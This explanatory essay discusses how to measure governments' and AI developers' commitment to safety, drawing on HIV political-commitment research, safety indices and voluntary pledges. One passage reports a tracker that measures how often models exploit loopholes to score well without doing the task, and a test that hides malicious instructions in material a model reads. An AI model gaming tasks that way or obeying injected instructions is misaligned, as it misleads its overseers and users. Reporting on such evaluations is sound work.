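# Measuring the commitment of governments and AI developers to safety

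## Why people try to measure commitment to AI safety

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through malfunction or misuse. Many governments, and most companies that build the most capable systems, say they are committed to it. Commitment here means a settled intention to pursue a goal and keep making the sacrifices it requires. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so anyone measuring commitment must infer it from evidence such as promises, laws, internal rules and budgets. Several organisations now collect such evidence about AI and publish the results as grades or rankings.

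In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI developers and gave none of them better than a C+. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, came first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades could reflect a company's intentions, its effort, its ability or how its products turn out, so they are not enough to conclude that Anthropic is fairly committed to safety and Mistral hardly at all.

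The institute averages several kinds of evidence into one letter grade. For risk assessment, the reviewers looked at tests that companies had run, and the institute's definition excludes stated commitments. For current harms, they looked at results, such as how models score on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They also judged safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer links dangerous capabilities of its models to required safeguards, and gave some credit for stated strategies for controlling future systems. The grade probably also reflects ability, since a firm with hundreds of researchers can run more tests and publish more studies than a small firm that cares just as much.

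The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that because companies control what they disclose, its reviewers struggle to tell whether a company that discloses little is also doing little. People also readily infer intentions from practices. Five of the nine developers completed the institute's questionnaire, and in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said of this, "It shows that they care." It may, but the companies may also have responded because they had policy staff with time to do so, or because returning the questionnaire is one of the index's 37 indicators.

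The grades also do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. Other scorecards are narrower. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, covers only what companies disclose about their main models. IBM leads it with 95 points out of 100 and xAI has 14, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the startup Gray Swan, covers only how models behave. One of its tests counts how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time, against 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports. On another test, which hides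 malicious instructions in material that the model reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did better than any rival. Google DeepMind's commitment to safety is presumably the same whichever model or test is used, yet its results range from poor to excellent, so a model's behaviour is at best indirect evidence of what its maker intends.

### Governments, developers and what they mean by safety

AI developers and governments both make commitments about AI safety. Developers are the companies that train advanced models, and they decide what to test, what to release and when to hold back. Governments decide what developers must do, and some also run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

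A developer that takes safety seriously will sometimes have to give up revenue, and doing so is fairly good evidence of its commitment. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The reviewers criticised the military work that Anthropic did take on. Government motives are often harder to judge. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The order alone does not show whether the government was committed to AI safety or to keeping a strategic technology out of foreign hands.

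The word "safety" also covers many kinds of harm. Some are happening now. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged a relative's self-harm, and armed forces use AI to help choose targets. Others are catastrophic risks, such as AI causing deaths on a vast scale or people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. An actor can care about one kind and ignore the other. In the July 2026 index, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a C- for current harms, well ahead of Meta's D-. All three got an F for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks, and no company got better than a D+ in that category.

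Some developers also dispute where the danger lies. Mistral publishes the weights of its models (the numbers that make a model work), so anyone can run and alter them. The company told Axios that it is itself a risk to let a handful of firms decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. On this view, openness is a safety measure, and a reviewer who marks Mistral down for it mistakes a different idea of safety for a lack of commitment. But Mistral also did badly in areas that have little to do with openness. For example, it got an F for governance and accountability, which covers things like whistleblower protection.

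### Who wants to know

Voters want to tell candidates apart. In a Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to back a candidate who supports stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Newsweek published a scorecard of lawmakers' positions on AI before the November 2026 US midterm elections, but it probably didn't sway many people. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports post-election polling by the Republican firm Cygnal in which AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. If voters like guardrails but seldom vote on them, a candidate gains a little by promising them and loses almost nothing by later dropping the promise, which a scorecard of positions would not show.

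Regulators can check whether a company obeyed a rule without judging its intentions, but rules leave companies some discretion. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers, including xAI, published or updated fuller safety frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached, and that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. A regulator reading such a framework needs some idea of what the company would do when nobody is checking.

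Safety failures cost investors money. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public for the first time devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. The risks range from lawsuits to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes from the filing. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*, James Ooi, a market strategist at the brokerage Tiger Brokers, welcomed the candour as a sign of the company's "stated commitment" to balancing commercial interests with safety. The disclosures do not by themselves demonstrate that commitment, because a company that sells shares on Wall Street has to disclose what could go wrong, and its lawyers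 have other reasons to leave nothing out.

Rival developers have perhaps the most direct interest in each other's commitment to safety. Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious incident involving any developer's system could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation of the whole industry. Developers' willingness to hold back also depends on their rivals, and none has offered to pause first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing work on the most advanced models, but, according to the Future of Life Institute, only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time and on terms that others can verify. Governments negotiating a treaty on such a pause would face the same difficulty, because each would want evidence that the other meant to keep to the deal even when doing so went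 against its interests.

Researchers, by contrast, want to measure commitment to find out whether it makes any difference. Their needs can conflict with those of campaigners. According to a summary of the index by the Future of Life Institute (2026), the index is meant to make safety practices visible and comparable, and so put reputational pressure on companies to do better. Once companies know what earns marks, they have a reason to do those things whether or not they care about safety. That may suit campaigners, but it makes the score unreliable as evidence of the companies' intentions.

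### Concepts, indicators and indices

Suppose someone wants to know how committed a neighbour is to learning the piano. Commitment is the concept, the thing they want to know about but cannot see. An indicator is an observable fact they use as evidence of it, such as the hours she practises each week or the share of her income she spends on lessons. An index is a single score that combines several indicators, for instance by marking each out of ten and taking the average.

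Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Hours of piano practice are an imperfect measure of commitment, because a neighbour with two jobs who practises for one hour a week may be more committed than a retired one who plays for ten. Skill is a worse measure, because it depends so much on talent and childhood lessons. Reliability is consistency. If two people count a neighbour's hours in the same week and get very different numbers, the count is unreliable. A measure can be perfectly reliable and still not valid. An electric piano that logs every minute gives an exact figure for practice, but the log would not show that she only plays to please her mother.

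In *Monitoring Population and Health Program Efforts with Composite Indices*, Tsui, Ross and colleagues (2001) distinguish several kinds of validity and reliability. A measure has content validity if its indicators adequately represent the concept, and criterion validity if it agrees with a trusted independent standard. They use "construct validity" for a statistical test of whether the indicators relate to one another as theory predicts, though the term also has a broader meaning, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. A measure can be unreliable between occasions, between raters, or within a single rater's answers to related questions.

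Criterion validity is the most convincing kind of validity when it is available. In 1999 experts rated maternal health services in 49 developing countries, and Tsui and colleagues describe a check of one item, the share of births with a trained attendant present, against survey data from 23 of the countries. The average was 55% in the surveys and 56% in the experts' estimates, and the two sets of figures also matched fairly well country by country (an R² of 0.70, where 1 would mean that one set predicts the other perfectly). Researchers have no similar check for commitment because no instrument directly measures what a government or company really intends, so they have to rely on weaker, less direct tests.

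### Where the measurement of commitment came from

The approach grew out of family planning. Researchers first scored the effort behind national family planning programmes in 1972 and have used a standard method since 1982, as Tsui and colleagues recount. They wanted a score for effort because birth rates tend to fall as a country grows richer and better educated, and they needed to know what the programmes added. People who know a country's programme well, among them local officials, donor staff and informed outsiders, answer about 120 questions, which yield scores from 0 to 4 on 30 features of the programme. The average score rose from 20% of the maximum in 1972 to 54% in 1999.

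In 2000 the US aid agency USAID, the UN's AIDS programme UNAIDS and a consultancy-run project called POLICY applied the approach to HIV in the AIDS Program Effort Index. In each of 38 countries, between 15 and 25 knowledgeable people rated 100 items in 11 categories, including political support, resources and human rights. The designers excluded outputs such as condom use. Raters thought that political commitment had risen steeply since 1998, especially in eastern and southern Africa, while resources had barely grown. In 2001 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration of Commitment on HIV/AIDS, and the *Progress Report on the Global Response to the HIV/AIDS Epidemic, 2003* (2003) lists national spending, government policies and the index as indicators of national commitment and action. A revised index covered 54 countries in 2003, according to *AIDS Program Effort Index (API)* (2006).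 But the work was slow and laborious, and the health-data project Data for Impact counts only two main rounds. *Indicators of political commitment to respond to HIV* (Goldberg, Fox and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the index and its two main competitors and found that nobody had systematically assessed whether any of them was valid.

### How far HIV resembles AI

Efforts to measure governments' commitment to fighting HIV are a useful precedent. Governments had reasons, such as foreign aid, to sound committed whether or not they were, so researchers looked separately at what governments said, what institutions they set up and what they spent. Researchers could divide the evidence on AI developers in the same way, since developers also gain by sounding careful and have rules and budgets that an outsider with enough access could compare with their promises.

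Most of the differences make commitment harder to measure for AI than for HIV. With data on dozens of countries, a researcher can estimate what a government would be expected to spend on HIV given its income and epidemic, and then see which governments spend more. Nine AI developers that differ in almost every respect are a poor basis for such an estimate. HIV also has countable outcomes, such as infections, deaths and patients on treatment, though governments only partly control them. The worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened, and their absence so far is no evidence of who is working to prevent them. Lawsuits and incident reports do record present harms, though the Future of Life Institute expects its own benchmarks and documented incidents to understate them.

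The two indexes also use different kinds of raters. Those who scored HIV programmes often worked in or alongside them, so they knew things that were not in public documents. But raters in different countries probably applied different standards, so the index's designers did not publish a country ranking at first. The AI index's seven reviewers judge every company on the same scale, but they work largely from public material and must assume that official company reports are true. Axios notes that several of them already share significant worries about advanced AI.

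The AIDS Program Effort Index was intended to have at least two years between rounds. The Future of Life Institute grades AI developers twice a year, and between its winter 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A settled intention should not change that quickly, so either these companies changed their minds within months or the grades reflect other things. A likely reason for xAI's fall is that it did not return the questionnaire this time.

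## What commitment is, and what it is not

When a government fails to act on a problem it claims to care about, critics usually blame a lack of political will. The phrase means nearly the same as commitment, and people use it loosely. Linn Hammergren, in a 1998 paper for USAID, called it "the slipperiest concept in the policy lexicon". One difficulty is that people tend to infer political will from results. *Corruption and Political Will*, from the Duke Center for International Development, points out that people conclude the will must have been there if a reform succeeds, but cannot tell whether a lack of will was the reason if it fails.

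Researchers have done much the same with HIV, praising governments with low infection rates for their commitment and faulting those with high rates. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2011) object in *Conceptual and methodological challenges to measuring political commitment to respond to HIV* that infection rates also depend on other things. Infections fell in Zimbabwe, Kenya and Haiti, though none of their governments stood out for commitment to prevention. Botswana's government treated people with HIV effectively but had little success in preventing new infections. Anyone who wants to know whether commitment leads to success has to measure the two separately.

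### Definitions

In *Defining Political Will*, Post, Raile and Raile (2010) describe political will as "the extent of committed support among key decision makers" for one particular solution to one particular problem. Their full definition has four parts:

1. A sufficient set of decision makers
2. shares an understanding of a particular problem on the formal agenda and
3. is committed to supporting
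4. a solution that they all recognise and that could work.

For a law requiring outside testing of advanced AI models, a sufficient set of decision makers means enough people to pass, carry out and enforce it, including everyone who could block it. The formal agenda is the list of matters that decision makers have agreed to consider seriously. They must also agree on what the problem is, because Post and colleagues think that people aiming at different problems do not share a single will. This seems too strict, since a testing law could pass with the votes of some legislators who fear AI-designed bioweapons and others who only want to protect children from chatbots. But such a coalition may well break up once somebody has to decide what the tests are for.

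Committed support is the core of the definition and the hardest part to observe. Post and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as whether leaders have staked their reputations on a promise, whether they have assigned analysts to the problem, and who can punish them for backing down. The definition also requires that the solution could work, so empty gestures, such as firing a scapegoat or studying a problem until people lose interest, don't count as political will.

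Post and colleagues do not specify how long the support has to last. *Identifying and Assessing Political Will for Anti-Corruption Efforts* (Brinkerhoff, 1999) defines political will as the commitment to act towards a set of objectives and "to sustain the costs of those actions over time". Brinkerhoff looks for continuity of effort because a minister can easily arrest a few corrupt officials and then move on. He also asks where the initiative came from. A developer that publishes a safety framework just before a legal deadline does poorly on initiative, though Brinkerhoff notes that some governments gradually become committed to reforms that others started.

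Fox and colleagues reviewed how researchers had judged governments' commitment to fighting HIV and sorted what they found into three dimensions. Expressed commitment is what leaders say about the problem, and how early and how often they say it. Institutional commitment is the laws, bodies and procedures that a government sets up. Budgetary commitment is the money it allocates, though Fox and colleagues consider money paid out a firmer measure than money pledged. Looking at only one dimension can mislead, because a government may make speeches to attract donors, set up a programme and then underfund it, or fund a programme that its own president undermines in public.

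The three dimensions are best used to sort the evidence for commitment. A government could have the statements, institutions and budgets for cynical reasons and still not be committed. Fox and colleagues recognize that leaders can fake commitment. Drawing on research into public utilities in Latin America, they distinguish "true believers" in a policy from "converts", who adopt it because voters or international institutions want it and then carry it out in line with what they really think. The willingness to keep bearing costs, which Brinkerhoff describes, is closer to commitment itself.

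### Whether capacity counts

The two teams disagree about whether an actor's ability to carry out a policy is part of its commitment. Post and colleagues think it is. They study political will to learn whether a policy will happen, and they worry that a definition without capacity would mistake political tricks for will, commonly approving a policy and then denying it the means to work. They point out that governments often set up anti-corruption bodies with too little money or power to fight corruption.

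Fox and colleagues distinguish commitment from capacity, which they define as a state's ability to carry out decisions, raise resources and enforce rules. They argue that a state can be committed without having much capacity. Researchers should therefore measure capacity separately and control for it by comparing what each government does with what others in similar circumstances do.

The choice can reverse which of two governments is judged more committed. Imagine two countries, each with ten million people and an equally serious HIV epidemic. The poor country's government has a budget of $1 billion a year. Its president, parliament and health ministry all regard HIV as the country's worst problem, and they spend $40 million on it, or $4 per person. Half the rural clinics have no nurse, so most patients go untreated. The rich country's government has a budget of $100 billion a year and spends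 $200 million on HIV, or $20 per person. Its hospitals treat nearly everyone, but its leaders seldom think about the disease and would cut the programme at the first sign of a recession.

If commitment is measured separately from capacity, the poor country is clearly more committed, since it devotes 4% of its budget to HIV and the rich country only 0.2%. Under Post and colleagues' definition, the poor country lacks political will because it does not have the means to make its solution work. Strictly, the rich country lacks it too, because its leaders' support is so weak. But anyone who scored the two countries on each part of the definition and added up the scores could easily rank the rich country higher because of its money, staff and hospitals.

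Post and colleagues are right to worry about tricks, but these can be caught without building capacity into the definition of commitment. A government that withholds available money from its own programme reveals something about its intentions, which a government with no money to give does not. Comparing what an actor spends with what it could afford therefore exposes the trick without penalising poor actors. So if commitment is a settled intention, it makes more sense to treat capacity separately. Post and colleagues' approach is more useful to someone who has to rely on the outcome. For instance, a government negotiating an AI treaty gains little from a partner that sincerely wants to inspect data centres but has no inspectors.

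Will and capacity are hard to separate completely, because what people think they can do affects what they try to do. In *Unpacking the concept of political will to confront corruption* (2010), a brief for the anti-corruption resource centre U4, Brinkerhoff observes that officials who doubt they have the means to succeed may decide not to try, and outsiders then mistake their caution for unwillingness. Transparency International describes a scheme by Carmen Malena that divides political will into wanting to act, feeling able to act and feeling obliged to act. An official could want to regulate AI but feel neither able nor obliged to do so.

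Capacity can also be a result of commitment. Suppose a developer with ten safety researchers hires two hundred more because it wants to test its models properly. An evaluator who counts the new staff as capacity and adjusts for it will discard strong evidence of the developer's commitment. It is safer to adjust only for resources that the actor would have regardless of its attitude to safety, such as its revenue or total computing power.

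### Words and deeds

Fox and colleagues group institutions and budgets together as demonstrated commitment because they consider both more concrete than statements. They then classify countries by whether stated and demonstrated commitment are each high or low. The result has four cells, although they call it a "four-by-four table". The AI actors below are invented.

| Label | Stated | Demonstrated | Countries suggested | Invented AI actor |
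|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | High | High | Uganda, Botswana, Brazil, Thailand | A developer that promises outside testing before every release, pays for it, and has postponed a launch because the testers wanted more time |
| Rhetorical | High | Low | Senegal | A government that hosts summits on catastrophic risk and gives its AI safety institute six staff |
| Objective | Low | High | Rwanda | A developer that hardly mentions safety in public but has a large testing team and cancels models that fail |
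| Uncommitted | Low | Low | Russia, India, China | A developer with no safety policy that releases each model as soon as it is finished |

Fox and colleagues use the countries as illustrations and acknowledge that each placement would need systematic testing. Senegal's placement is doubtful. Researchers had praised its government for discussing HIV openly and working with religious leaders, but Fox and colleagues note that it spent modestly and that few patients received treatment. However, few people in Senegal were living with HIV, so a modest budget may have been about right. Fox and colleagues themselves also argue that treatment coverage is an output of commitment and should not be used to measure it.

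Rwanda's government built institutions and funded treatment while saying little about HIV as a threat to public health, and some observers wondered whether its commitment was more strategic than genuine. Governments can act without being sincere, especially when foreign donors reward the action. But actions are better evidence of commitment than speeches, because they usually take more money and effort.

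For AI developers, the hardest cells to tell apart are "objective" and "uncommitted", because a silent company may publish nothing about its testing. A researcher can still look up a silent government's laws and often its health budget.

The label "credible" is also misleading, because the table tests only whether words and deeds agree. Elsewhere in their paper, Fox and colleagues use the term as political scientists do, for a commitment that a government cannot easily reverse. The invented developer that pays for outside testing is doing what it said it would, but it could stop next month. Others cannot safely rely on its commitment until stopping would be difficult or expensive.

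### Committed to what, and by what means

Cuba's response to HIV is a difficult case for any definition of commitment. *The HIV/AIDS epidemic in Cuba* (de Arazoza, Joanes and colleagues, 2007) reports that the government set up its HIV programme in 1983, about two years before it detected its first case. Until 1994 the health service kept people who tested positive in sanatoria. *Recommendations for increasing the use of HIV/AIDS resource allocation models* describes the programme's testing and contact tracing as compulsory. Between 2000 and 2005 the programme carried out an average of 1.6 million tests a year in a country of 11.2 million people. UNAIDS estimated that 0.1% of Cuban adults had HIV, the lowest share in the Caribbean, compared with more than 3% in Haiti and the Bahamas.

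It is hard to deny that Cuba's government was determined to stop HIV, though many people condemned the quarantine. The greatest sacrifice in the sanatoria was the patients' freedom, and imposing a sacrifice on others is poor evidence of commitment. The early start and the scale of the testing are better evidence. The low infection rate adds little. De Arazoza and colleagues, some of whom worked for Cuba's health ministry, think testing and tracing may explain the low rate, but they lacked the data on sexual behaviour to rule out other causes. *Conflicting Views in Narratives on HIV Transmission via Medical Care* also raises the objection that Cuba had no blood test until 1986, by which time the virus should already have spread widely.

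A government could announce a national programme for "AI safety", pass three laws, set up a licensing authority and hire two thousand inspectors to make sure that chatbots never criticise the ruling party. An index that counted laws, staff or mentions of safety would rank this government near the top, although its commitment is to controlling what people can read. Post and colleagues insist that commitment be to a particular problem, so an evaluator has to ask what the inspectors are looking for. If the same authority also checks whether models help people to make nerve agents, that part of its work counts as commitment to safety.

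A developer that favours open release on safety grounds, as Mistral does, has the same goal as a rival that keeps its weights private, but disagrees about the means. The developer may be wrong, and the mistake would be serious, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. Open release can also be good for business, because free models attract users, so the policy alone isn't much evidence of commitment. Paying for thorough tests before each release, or holding back a model that failed them even though customers were waiting, would be stronger evidence.

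Researchers who study HIV have dealt with such cases in two ways. The historian Peter Baldwin compared countries that used coercion, such as quarantine and forced treatment, with those that relied on education and counselling. Fox and colleagues point out that either kind of country could be committed under his approach. The political scientist Evan Lieberman instead measured how closely each country's policies followed the "Geneva Consensus", his term for the international standards set by the World Health Organization and UNAIDS, which include human rights. By his measure, a state that violates those rights is not committed to fighting HIV, whatever it says, builds or spends.

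If a measure of commitment ignores which policies a government chooses, useless or harmful policies can raise the government's score. Yahya Jammeh, then president of the Gambia, promoted his own herbal remedy for HIV and set up a state-run programme to provide it. A researcher who only counted speeches and programmes would have to call him committed. South Africa's leaders would also score higher for talking about HIV, although some of them were questioning established science when they did.

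Tying the measure to an approved standard avoids this, but the standard may be wrong. Male circumcision was once a fringe idea for preventing HIV in Africa and later became accepted practice, while promoting only condoms was once accepted dogma and experts later considered it ineffective. A government that backed circumcision early would have looked uncommitted under this measure even though it was right. Fox and colleagues also warn that leaders who care about their international reputation may avoid promising experiments, and leaders who want to show independence may adopt fringe policies out of defiance. And if researchers refuse to call a country like Cuba committed, they may draw the wrong conclusions about how commitment affects infection rates.

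An approved standard would be harder to defend for AI than it was for HIV. No body has the standing in AI that the World Health Organization has in health, and experts still disagree about basic questions such as whether open release makes people safer. A score tied to one side's answer would partly measure whether a company agrees with the graders. It is better to be strict about the goal and neutral about the means, but to exclude policies whose supporters know they will not work, as Post and colleagues do. That rule would exclude tests that a developer has designed so that it will pass, but not open release by a developer that sincerely believes in it. A drawback of measuring intentions is that the rule would also not exclude Jammeh's remedy if he really believed in it.

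Fox and colleagues do not choose between the two approaches themselves. They ask researchers to make the choice openly, as the fourth of seven steps:

1. Examine what leaders say, and when and how often they say it.
2. Find out which laws, policies and institutions exist.
3. Calculate how much money the government has pledged and allocated.
4. Decide whether to count only responses that respect human rights and scientific evidence.
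5. Take account of the state's capacity, and of contributions from foreign donors and charities.
6. Look at the results, and at whether their timing and type fit the policy.
7. Consider other explanations for the results.

Someone who only wants to measure commitment can stop after the fifth step, because the later steps are about its effects. Outside contributions matter for AI as well. If a university or a government institute tests a developer's models for free, the models may be well tested even though the developer has made little effort itself.

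### Whether a company or a state can be committed

Intentions belong to people, and a state or a company consists of many people who want different things. Most definitions avoid this problem by treating political will as an individual's commitment to change, according to *Building Political Will to Combat Corruption* (2021), a policy brief from ICLD, a Swedish centre for local democracy. Post and colleagues disagree with this approach, arguing that one person's preferences are not political will unless that person is a dictator who can force them on everybody else. They say a group has political will when the people who could together put a policy into effect are prepared to support it.

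A group's will can therefore change even if none of its members change their minds. In early 2010 the Democrats had the 60 votes they needed to end debate on health-care reform in the US Senate, until a Republican won a special election in Massachusetts. The remaining Democrats could have wanted reform as much as before, but there were no longer enough of them to end debate. Instead, the House passed the Senate's existing bill, and Democrats then changed parts of it through a budget procedure that opponents could not block in the same way.

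The same reasoning works for companies. If a developer has two hundred safety researchers who would all gladly delay a release, but the chief executive can overrule them, they are not a sufficient set, and their sincerity is a poor guide to what the company will do. Where a founder controls most of the votes, the company's commitment is more or less the founder's own, just as Post and colleagues say that political will under an autocrat is virtually the autocrat's intention. That commitment may be very strong, but it could disappear when the founder retires. In a company where the board, the chief executive and the head of safety can each stop a release, a dangerous model stays unreleased as long as any one of them keeps opposing its release.

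Members of a group may also disagree openly. In *Political commitment and implementation*, Morse, Colombini and colleagues (2025) used Fox and colleagues' three dimensions to study how Mexico's health system responds to violence against women. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current and former policymakers. Half of the policymakers thought that then-president Andrés Manuel López Obrador showed no commitment to the issue, though the researchers found some commitment among health ministry officials. The laws were in place and the budget included money for the purpose, but the system for monitoring the policies did not work as intended, and it was unclear whether officials had used the money correctly. A single score for Mexico would have hidden the apparent difference in commitment between the president and some of the officials responsible.

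Fox and colleagues see a similar problem in federal countries, where states or provinces may act independently. They suggest either scoring each one separately or averaging the scores. Separate scores are safer, because an average ignores who has the power to decide. If nine of a company's ten directors want to delay a release and the tenth owns most of the shares, it would be wrong to call the company 90% committed to the delay.

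## Stated commitments, and whether they are kept

Statements are the easiest evidence of commitment to collect, because governments and companies want people to hear them. To compare many actors, a researcher has to turn their statements into numbers. Checking whether the actors then did what they said takes more work.

### Turning statements into data

The simplest method is to count words. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) found that the word "safety" does not appear in the Statement on AI for Prosperity that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued in 2025. A count should allow for length, since five mentions in one page show more attention than five in fifty pages. The result also depends on which words are counted. On September 29, 2026, President Trump told US officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever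 the law allowed, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A count of "artificial intelligence" in White House documents will probably show a steep fall that autumn, even though Trump signed a safety agreement with six technology companies on the day he gave that instruction.

Another method is to date an actor's first statement, on the theory that leaders who spoke up early cared more. Kraus traces the first mention of artificial intelligence in G7 documents to a 1982 address by the French president François Mitterrand, but the term then effectively disappeared from the record until 2016, so the early date is very weak evidence of commitment. Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, long before he founded xAI. He would rank near the top by date, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F.

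Researchers can also read each statement and rate its tone and specificity according to written rules. One such indicator, from the Future of Life Institute, covers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company's leaders talk about catastrophic risks. Its file on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shows how tone can change. In 2015 he said that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us". In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable".

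How alarmed leaders sound is better evidence of what they believe about a risk than of what they would give up to reduce it. Altman may sound less alarmed than he did because he now thinks the danger is smaller, so the change doesn't necessarily mean he is less committed to safety. Alarm can also rise while commitment falls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, and his warnings have become sharper, but in February 2026 his company weakened its promise to pause development.

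### What governments have said since 2023

Kraus argues that democracies have turned away from AI safety, and much of his evidence is the language of summits. In November 2023 Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 29 governments signed a declaration. The declaration's agenda, quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), begins with "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" and then covers policies for dealing with them. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

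France shifted the focus to economic opportunity at its 2025 meeting in Paris, which it called the AI Action Summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, which discussed AI ethics, and US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". India called the 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. There, according to the Future of Life Institute, Altman said that "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms", which would mean relying on dangerous systems to work out how to govern them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confined his remarks on risk that year to unequal access, changes in work and the need for governments to set "rules of the road". But executives' speeches are weak evidence of what governments think, and the names of summits are even weaker evidence, since the Seoul summit did not have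 "safety" in its title either.

The G7's documents changed in a similar way. In 2023 its members produced a code of conduct that asked developers to test their models for biological threats and the ability to copy themselves. The members still discussed risks in 2024, but Kraus found that their main worries in the 2025 statement were the strain on power grids and missing out on the technology.

Kraus's examples are good evidence that the G7 governments changed their joint statements, but weaker evidence of a "retreat". He picks them without applying one set of rules to every document, though he lists counterexamples, such as 18 new AI laws in California and joint testing by several countries' AI safety institutes. His history shows that G7 statements between 2016 and 2018 focused mostly on AI's benefits, so the caution of 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, may have been unusual. Joint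 statements also need everyone's agreement, so one government can remove a word that the other six wanted to keep. Kraus considers the change of US president a major cause of the shift.

A government can also stop using the word "safety" without giving up the goal. Some US Republicans had come to regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and Kraus allows that this may have been largely a rebranding, though the institute also said it would no longer focus on bias. Crowell & Moring recount that in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before their release. The administration had complained about burdensome regulation for more than a year, and Vance's speech in Paris gave little hint of such a scheme.

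France's change of position on the EU's AI Act reveals more than a word count does. In 2022 it proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. About eighteen months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million to build such models, and one of its co-founders, a former government minister, was warning that compliance costs could kill it. France's first position had been easy to take because the country had no such company to protect at the time.

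### What makes a promise informative

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if an insincere speaker can make it as easily as a sincere one. Cheap talk can still be useful when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. For example, a developer that warns a rival about a security flaw in software they both use has little reason to lie. But a company that tells the public it cares about safety wants to be believed whether or not it does.

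A little arithmetic shows how much such a promise is worth. Let *p* be the share of companies that are committed, *a* the share of committed companies that make the promise, and *b* the share of uncommitted companies that make it too. The chance that a company making the promise is committed is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose that half of all companies are committed to safety, and that 95% of the committed companies and 90% of the others sign a pledge. A signature then raises the chance that a company is committed from 50% to only 51%. A refusal is more informative, since it lowers the chance to 33%. Now suppose that breaking the pledge leads to a heavy fine, so that 70% of committed companies sign and only 10% of the others do. A signature now raises the chance to 88%.

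A penalty for breaking a promise works only if people can tell when the promise has been broken. That takes precise wording, a deadline and an agreed test. One commitment in Google DeepMind's safety framework lacks all three. If a model poses a serious risk to public safety that Google has not reduced, the company writes, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where doing so will help. Google decides which information is relevant, which authorities are appropriate and whether sharing would help, and even then it promises only to aim to share. California's law SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and defines four kinds of event that count.

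The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is not legally binding, but it carries more weight than a bare promise because companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Meta presumably saw drawbacks to signing, which makes the other companies' signatures slightly better evidence of commitment. Meta may also have objected to the rules on principle.

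### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments ran to three pages and were often vague. For example, companies promised to empower trust and safety teams and to protect children, without saying how much would be enough. Wang and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept them.

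The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as closely as possible to the original. With 16 companies, this meant 480 judgements. They gathered what each company had published up to December 31, 2024, using an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed, and ignored leaks and press reports. On each indicator, a company got one point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

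| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
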